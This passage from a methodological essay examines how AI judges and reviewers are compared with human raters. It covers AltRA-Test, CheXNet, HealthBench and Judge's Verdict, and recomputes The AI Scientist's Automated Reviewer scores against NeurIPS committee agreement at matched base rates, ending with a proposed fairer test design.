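A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), drops the requirement that the same people label all the items, which 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, agreement with the model's labels included has to be reliably above 0.56.

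Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models, which passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompting method. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the model replaced a human rater. One would expect this if the model had learned the raters' shared view without their occasional mistakes.

One dataset of small photographs came with independently established labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts. Human annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. These results are encouraging for tasks where people rarely err. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators. They recommend using it only when human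 agreement is at least 0.2, because a random model can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

A model can also pass the test for the whole pool of annotators but fail it for one group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups of annotators, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

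### Four published comparisons

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared a neural network with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 chest X-rays. It made one of the best-known early claims that an AI system had outperformed doctors. The network's F1 was 0.435 and the radiologists' average was 0.387, although one radiologist scored 0.442.

There was no majority vote. Each radiologist's score was the average of four F1 scores, three against the other radiologists and one against CheXNet. The network's score was its average against the four radiologists. The human baseline therefore included agreement with the model. Because F1 is the same whichever of two raters serves as the reference, we can take that part out. If h is the average F1 between two radiologists,

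(3h + 0.435) / 4 = 0.387,

which gives h = 0.371. Measured against radiologists only, CheXNet's lead grows from 0.048 to 0.064, so the flaw in the baseline worked against the model.

The thresholds are a bigger concern. When the best attainable F1 is about 0.4, the highest score comes from flagging every X-ray with more than about a 20% chance of a positive label, a rule nobody would expect radiologists to follow. The network and the radiologists also worked from a single frontal image without the patient's history, which treated them equally but isn't how radiologists normally work. The confidence intervals accounted for the choice of X-rays but not for the choice of the four radiologists. The result is good evidence that CheXNet agreed with these radiologists more than they agreed with one another, but much weaker evidence that it was better at finding pneumonia.

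*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4.1 to decide whether chatbots' answers to health questions met criteria written by physicians, then compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on the same criteria. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.71, and it scored above the average physician in five of seven subject areas.

This design is close to fair, because the physicians were also scored against other physicians. However, each physician graded only some of the answers, so a physician's rank depends partly on which answers they received. We would also expect a grader that follows the common view without careless errors to beat the average physician. Following the common view this closely is mostly an advantage for a grader whose job is to apply physicians' criteria consistently, provided the common view is sound.

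*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of whether an answer matched a supplied correct answer. Three people had scored each of the 1,994 items. Han and colleagues compared the judges with individual annotators, because comparing them with a majority vote would have given the models a false lead. Pairs of humans had an average kappa of 0.801. Han and colleagues called 23 judges "human-like" and four "super-consistent".

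Those labels are less reliable than the kappas. They depend on how many standard deviations a judge's kappa is from the human average, but three annotators form only three pairs, and a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very unstable. It also measures how much the pairs differ, not how uncertain the comparison is. If the three human kappas had been 0.799, 0.800 and 0.801, a judge with 0.803 would be 3.7 standard deviations above average. If they had been 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, a judge with 0.77 would count as human-like.

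The human baseline is also hard to follow. Qwen2.5-72B has a positive z-score, which puts it above the human average, but its kappa is 0.785 and the human average is given as 0.801. The z-scores use a second baseline that varies with the judge, and the published values imply that it is near 0.78. The most consistent judge is only 0.012 above the 0.801 average. Each judge's score was also the average of two readings with the answers in different orders, which removes some of the noise present in a single human reading.

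**An image judge (November 2026).** In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied whether image generators draw better pictures when they first write a plan. A language model judge scored each picture from 0 to 2 on how well it showed its subject. To check the judge, four people rated 168 of the pictures.

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Judge against the majority of the four people | 0.729 |
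| Judge against each person | 0.532 to 0.581 |
| Average of the human pairs | 0.531 |

The main text says that the judge's score of 0.729 is higher than the agreement of any human pair. But that score compares the judge with four people, while each human pair score compares one person with one other. The paper's appendix gives a fairer comparison, in which the judge's average agreement with individuals is 0.556. This reduces its lead from about 0.20 to 0.025, so it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

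Xu and colleagues then ran a more useful check, in which two people rated pictures for 40 new prompts, made with and without the different kinds of plan. The judge scored pictures made with a short correct description of the subject 0.38 points higher than those made with the generator's own long plan, but the human raters scored them only 0.03 points higher. The gap between these two estimates is 2.2 standard errors, but it was one of four comparisons, so it could still be due to chance. Xu and colleagues dropped their claim that the short description was better. An earlier test had found no favouritism, but with 21 images per condition it could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points. A judge can match human raters on average and still favour one of the systems it is comparing, and the same could be true of HealthBench's grader.

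It is fairer to report the model's agreement with people alongside people's agreement with one another, and to do so for each task. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a judge model that flags chatbot behaviour likely to encourage emotional dependence. On 90 responses, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. A second study of 180 responses measured agreement on each rule separately. On the flattery rule, people agreed with one another 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time. The pooled kappa would have hidden this gap. Although there were only 20 responses per rule, the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to rely on the judge's flattery results.

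### Critiques of "superhuman" scores

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two language-understanding benchmarks on which models had overtaken the human baseline. People had often answered only a small sample of the questions, while the models answered the full test. Little was known about how well the human annotators were paid or how hard they tried. Some of the reference answers were also wrong, which favours models that have learned to reproduce the same mistakes.

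Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm claims about differences between people and models. Their checklist covers how researchers recruit participants, what instructions and tools they give them, and how they report results.

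A flawed human baseline doesn't show that the model is worse than people. The error can go in either direction, as it did with CheXNet, and a large lead on questions with known answers can remain despite most of these faults. But small leads are common, and the majority-vote fault alone can create a six-point lead.

Another reply is that the model should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work. If a platform's moderators are tired and have ten seconds per post, comparing the model with rested experts who have unlimited time would understate what it could add. This is a fair defence of a weak baseline, as long as the claim is "better than our moderators under current conditions" and not "better than humans".

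The most practical objection is cost, since few teams can afford dozens of specialists. But much of the improvement costs nothing, because leaving out the rater under test only changes how the evaluator analyses existing labels. Calderon et al. and Omar et al. both found that about 100 items with three labels each are often enough to decide whether a model can stand in for an annotator. To claim that the model outperforms specialists, an evaluator needs more than that, including some evidence of the true answers.

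## A published comparison recomputed: an AI reviewer of research papers

In March 2026, *Nature* published an account of The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas for machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Its developers also built an Automated Reviewer to grade those papers. They compared its accept-or-reject decisions with human ones and reported that it did about as well as human reviewers, with a higher F1. They used its scores as evidence that newer language models write better papers, a conclusion that depends partly on how good the reviewer is.

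The F1 scores in the comparison come from datasets with different base rates. The paper gives enough detail to recompute them at the same base rate. Most of the AI's lead then disappears or depends on how readily it accepts papers.

### The published result

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI. It reads a paper's text and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and writes five separate reviews. The same model then acts as an area chair and combines them into one decision.

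*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) scores the AI reviewer's decisions against the real decisions at ICLR. It uses 1,000 papers from 2017–2024 and a separate set from 2025. The 2025 decisions came after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. The human baseline comes from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. One committee's decisions serve as the reference labels, and the other's are scored against them.

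| | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

In 2025, the human committee recognises 83% of the rejected papers and 48% of the accepted ones, and the AI's rates are almost the reverse.

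Lu and colleagues describe the AI's performance as "superior or comparable" to human consistency on key metrics. Sakana AI, which led the project, announced that the reviewer "matches human performance". An earlier preprint, *The AI Scientist* (2024), called its reviewer "superhuman" because it scored an F1 of 0.57 on 500 ICLR papers, compared with 0.49 for the same NeurIPS baseline. That reviewer used the older model GPT-4o.

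### Rebuilding the human score

The counts behind the human score are in the supplement to the team's longer version of the paper, by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026):

| | Reference committee accepts | Reference committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other committee accepts | 99 | 96 | 195 |
| Other committee rejects | 107 | 462 | 569 |
| Total | 206 | 558 | 764 |

F1 is 198/(198 + 96 + 107) = 198/401, or 0.49. Accuracy is (99 + 462)/764, or 0.73. But a rule that rejects every paper also has an accuracy of 558/764, or 0.73. If the committees swap roles, the human accuracy stays the same and always rejecting scores 0.74, which is slightly higher. Accuracy therefore makes the human committee look no better than always rejecting, although its kappa of 0.31 shows that it agrees with the other committee well beyond chance.

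The 764 papers exclude the 118 that were withdrawn. Counting the withdrawn papers as rejections by both committees, as Beygelzimer and colleagues did, raises accuracy to 679/882, or 0.77, but leaves F1 at 0.49.

The AUC column in the published table adds no information beyond recall and specificity. The human AUC of 0.65 is the average of the two, as AUC always is when a rater gives only a yes or a no. The AI's AUCs of 0.69 and 0.65 also match the average of its recall and specificity, so they don't show how well the AI would rank papers if it used its full range of scores.

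The second-committee baseline is still one of the study's strengths, because neither committee influenced the other's decisions. Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) made a less fair comparison in *ReviewerToo*. Their AI system matched 81.8% of the decisions on a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, against 83.9% for the average human reviewer. But those reviewers had helped make the decisions they were scored on, so their figure is probably too high.

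### F1 at the same base rate

The NeurIPS reference committee accepted 27% of the papers. The ICLR samples had higher acceptance rates. Rejecting every paper is 65% accurate on the 2017–2024 papers and 56% accurate on the 2025 papers, so the acceptance rates are 35% and 44%.

We can estimate the scores at a common base rate by assuming that each side keeps its recall and specificity. Take 1,000 papers, of which the reference committee accepts 270, as at NeurIPS. With its 2025 error rates, the AI would accept 224 of the 270 and also 380 of the 730 rejected papers. Its F1 would be 448/(604 + 270), or 0.51. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

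| | F1 at 27% | F1 at 44% | Accuracy at 27% | Accuracy at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AI, 2017–2024 error rates | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| AI, 2025 error rates | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Accept everything | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The AI's published F1 lead over the human committee in 2025 was 0.17. It shrinks to 0.02 at the NeurIPS base rate of 27% and to 0.10 at the ICLR base rate of 44%. The 0.10 lead isn't very impressive, because accepting every paper also beats the committee on F1 at that base rate. The committee is more accurate at both base rates, though only just at 44% with the AI's earlier error rates. Neither is consistently ahead on kappa. At 27%, kappa is 0.31 for the committee and 0.29 or 0.22 for the AI, depending on which of the AI's error rates are used. At 44%, it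 is 0.32 for the committee and 0.36 or 0.29 for the AI.

Error rates measured at one base rate might not hold at another. A conference may accept more papers because the submissions are better or because its bar is lower, and a lower bar turns borderline rejections into acceptances. For a rough check using the NeurIPS data, Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' marks on borderline papers to work out what would have happened if both committees had been stricter or more lenient. They report the share of accepted papers that the other committee would have rejected, and F1 is one minus that share.

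| Papers that count as accepted | Share of the 764 papers | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special attention | 4% | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Acceptances, except those that could move down | 18% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Actual acceptances | 26% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Acceptances, plus rejections that could move up | 40% | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The same people judged the same papers, yet F1 rises from 0.11 to 0.57 and accuracy falls as more papers count as accepted. If error rates were fixed, F1 would be 0.55 at a base rate of 40%. This is close to the 0.57 in the table, so assuming fixed error rates seems good enough for this purpose.

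Lu and colleagues warn that the two conferences received different papers, so the comparison "is not exact". They had reasonable grounds for using it anyway, since ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment of its kind. They add in the supplement that the difference in papers could explain the AI's higher F1. But they could have adjusted for the base rate without new data, and they report the unadjusted lead as a finding.

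### Why a small P value doesn't settle it

The F1 lead has a P value below 0.001. Yamada and colleagues calculated it with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing papers and recomputes the scores. Every new ICLR sample still has a base rate near 35% or 44%, and every new NeurIPS sample has one near 27%. The test therefore shows that the lead would probably persist with other papers from the same two sources, but not how much of it comes from the difference in base rates.

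At the NeurIPS base rate, a rough calculation from the published error rates gives the AI a lead of 0.02 with its 2025 error rates, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.08. With the earlier error rates, the lead is 0.05 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.11. Chance could explain either one. (This treats each ICLR set as 1,000 papers. The margins printed beside the AI's F1 scores, ±0.09, are about what 100 papers would give, and they are wider than the margin the bootstrap gives for the whole difference between AI and humans.)

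For accuracy, Yamada and colleagues did equalise the base rates, by trimming each dataset to equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The AI then scored 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on the 2025 papers, against 0.66 for the human committee. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is the study's best support for calling the AI and the committee comparable, although the margin of error is nearly six points in each case.

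### The AI accepts far more papers

The AI accepted about 58% of the papers in the 2017–2024 sample and 66% of those in the 2025 sample. If it had matched ICLR's decisions perfectly, it would have accepted only 35% and 44%, respectively. The human committees accepted about 26%.

Accepting more papers can raise F1 even if the reviewer's judgement doesn't improve. Suppose the human committee reviews 1,000 papers at a base rate of 44% and accepts 308 of them, for an F1 of 0.57. If it then also accepts a random half of the papers it rejected, it accepts about 65% in total, nearly as many as the AI. Its F1 rises to 0.60, but its accuracy drops from 68% to 56%. A real committee that wanted to accept that many papers would pick the best of its rejections, so its F1 would probably be higher than 0.60.

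An experiment in the supplement shows that the AI's threshold moves easily. Yamada and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the AI what to do when unsure. They used a single review per paper instead of the panel of five.

| Prompt | Share accepted | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept when unsure | 92% | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| No added instruction | 59% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
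| Reject when unsure | 32% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Yamada and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from either instruction and kept the original prompt. F1 hardly changes between the last two rows, but the stricter prompt raises accuracy by nine points and brings the share of accepted papers close to the real share.

The stricter version also provides the strongest evidence in the AI's favor. At the NeurIPS base rate, it would accept about 29% of papers, close to the human rate, and score an F1 of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.49 and 0.73 for the human committee. The AI may therefore do better with a threshold close to the committee's than with the lenient one its developers chose. The evidence is weak, though, because the published margins of error on recall and specificity are eight to ten points. The sample's base rate also matches that of the 2017–2024 papers,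 whose decisions may have been in the model's training data.

### Which papers were in the samples

The supplement's description of the validation gives the size of the 2017–2024 sample but not how the researchers drew it. It states that they removed withdrawn papers from the human data but does not mention withdrawals at ICLR.

Sahu and colleagues count 3,708 acceptances and 5,019 rejections among 11,672 submissions to ICLR 2025, which means that 42% of the papers that received a decision were accepted, but only 32% of all submissions. The 2025 sample's acceptance rate of 44% therefore suggests that it left out withdrawn papers. It is less clear whether the earlier sample did. Combining those figures with the nine-year totals from Huang gives an acceptance rate for 2017–2024 of about 38% of decided papers and 31% of all submissions, and the sample's 35% falls between them.

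Leaving out withdrawn papers on both sides is consistent, but it removes many weak papers that a reviewer should reject. Authors withdrew about a quarter of the ICLR 2025 submissions. Including them would lower the AI's 2025 F1 from 0.67 to 0.57 if it accepted withdrawn papers at the same rate as rejected ones, or to 0.62 if it accepted them at half that rate. The human F1 at NeurIPS would stay at 0.49.

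Huang's simulated ICLR committees, which disagreed on 20–25% of papers, allow a comparison within one conference. If two committees each accept 42% of papers and disagree on 25%, their F1 is 1 − 0.25/0.84, or 0.70. The same method underestimated disagreement at NeurIPS by almost five points. A similar error here would put disagreement at about 30% and F1 at 0.64. The AI's F1 of 0.67 is between these two values, but its accuracy of 0.63 is below the committees' 0.70 to 0.75. A simulation is weaker evidence than a real second committee, but this one gives no reason to think the AI beats people on F1.

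### A ranking that reversed when acceptance rates matched

The choice of threshold can also decide which of two AI methods looks better. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested this on all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that had reviewer scores. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and gave it only titles and abstracts. In one method, called direct rating, the model scored each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it chose the better paper in each of many pairs, and an Elo formula like the one used in chess converted the results into ratings.

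A paper counted as positive if its average human score was at least 6. Huang and Zhou first applied the same cut-off to the AI's scores. They then adjusted each method's cut-off to reject 59.5% of the papers, the same share as the human scores did.

| | Kappa with a cut-off of 6 | Kappa with matched acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo | 0.076 | 0.079 |

With the fixed cut-off, direct rating looked useless because it gave almost every paper a passing score. It rejected only 0.5% of the papers that people had scored below 6. In the original tests, it gave a 7 to a submission that all three human reviewers had given a 1. But direct rating ranked the papers slightly better than Elo did, and after matching its kappa was higher (95% interval for the difference, 0.006 to 0.058). It also used about a quarter as many calls to the model.

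Rejecting every paper was 59.5% accurate, and none of the methods did better. When Huang and Zhou replaced the score-based labels with ICLR's actual decisions, direct rating was more accurate than rejecting every paper by 0.3 percentage points. One human reviewer, scored against the average of a paper's other reviewers, had a kappa of 0.341.

A sample with the same acceptance rate as the full set of submissions can still overstate a model's agreement with human decisions if its papers are unusually easy to judge. Elo's kappa was 0.267 on a sample of 232 papers that was chosen to include many more very high and very low scores but had a similar acceptance rate. On the full set, where most papers are closer to the borderline, its kappa was 0.076.

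GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, and reading only abstracts is a severe handicap, so these results don't show the limit of what AI reviewers can do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer systems ranked pairs of papers in the order implied by signals such as citations and acceptance decisions. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, was right on 83.0% of pairs. That suggests much better ranking, but a conference using such a system would still have to choose an acceptance threshold.

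Citations are only a proxy for quality, but they give some evidence that doesn't come from reviewers' verdicts. For 126 of the papers in the smaller sample, human scores correlated at 0.57 with later citations, while the best AI method reached 0.38. Acceptance can itself bring a paper more readers, but the human scores also predicted citations when accepted and rejected papers were analyzed separately.

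### Judging the criticisms instead of the verdict

If two reviewers reject a paper, one because of a fatal flaw in the experiment and the other because of a misreading, a score based on their verdicts treats them as equally good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore split reviews into individual criticisms and asked experts to judge each one.

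Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three, the AI reviewer using GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Reviewers using Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

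This is better evidence of useful reviewing than agreement on accept or reject, and it favours the AI more than the verdict scores do. However, Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper, and they averaged 4.2, compared with 8.8 in the human reviews. A person who lists every small problem will have a lower share of significant points than one who picks the best five, so part of the gap may come from this limit. The AI reviewers also had to follow a format that required supporting quotations, which probably helped them on evidence. All 82 papers had been published, so the study can't show whether an AI would recognise a paper that deserves rejection.

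Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, while pairs of human reviewers overlapped on 3%. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews all come from one model with the same prompt, so they are likely to overlap at least as much, and combining them would not remove any blind spot they share. However, no human had raised 26% of the AI reviewers' points, and Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

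### A fairer test

The existing NeurIPS data can't answer the question. Beygelzimer and colleagues published both sets of reviews for the duplicated papers that the conference accepted, but for rejected papers only if the authors agreed. Outsiders could measure the AI's recall on these papers but not its specificity. The papers also date from 2021, so a current model may have been trained on the decisions.

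A conference could run a better test during its normal reviewing:

1. Draw a random sample of submissions and send each paper to two separate human committees, as NeurIPS did. Run the AI on the same submitted versions, because a final version may have improved in response to the reviews or may even state that the conference accepted it.
2. Score the AI against each committee, and score the committees against each other. All the scores then come from the same papers and nearly the same base rate.
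3. Set the AI's threshold on the previous year's papers so that it accepts about as many as a human committee does, and fix it before anyone sees the new decisions. If the AI's natural threshold is also of interest, report that result separately.
4. Record the AI's decision on every paper before authors can withdraw it. Report the results with and without withdrawn papers.
5. Publish all four counts for each comparison, along with the scores for accepting everything and rejecting everything. Use a paired test for the difference between the AI and the second committee.
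6. Have experts rate a sample of the criticisms without knowing who wrote them, with the same limit on length for people and AI.

The extra work is mostly in running the second human committee, since some conferences already produce AI reviews on a large scale. AAAI did so for all 22,977 main-track submissions in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. A sample the size of the NeurIPS one could detect moderate differences. If either the AI or the second committee, but not both, matched the reference committee on 30% of 764 papers, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about four percentage points.
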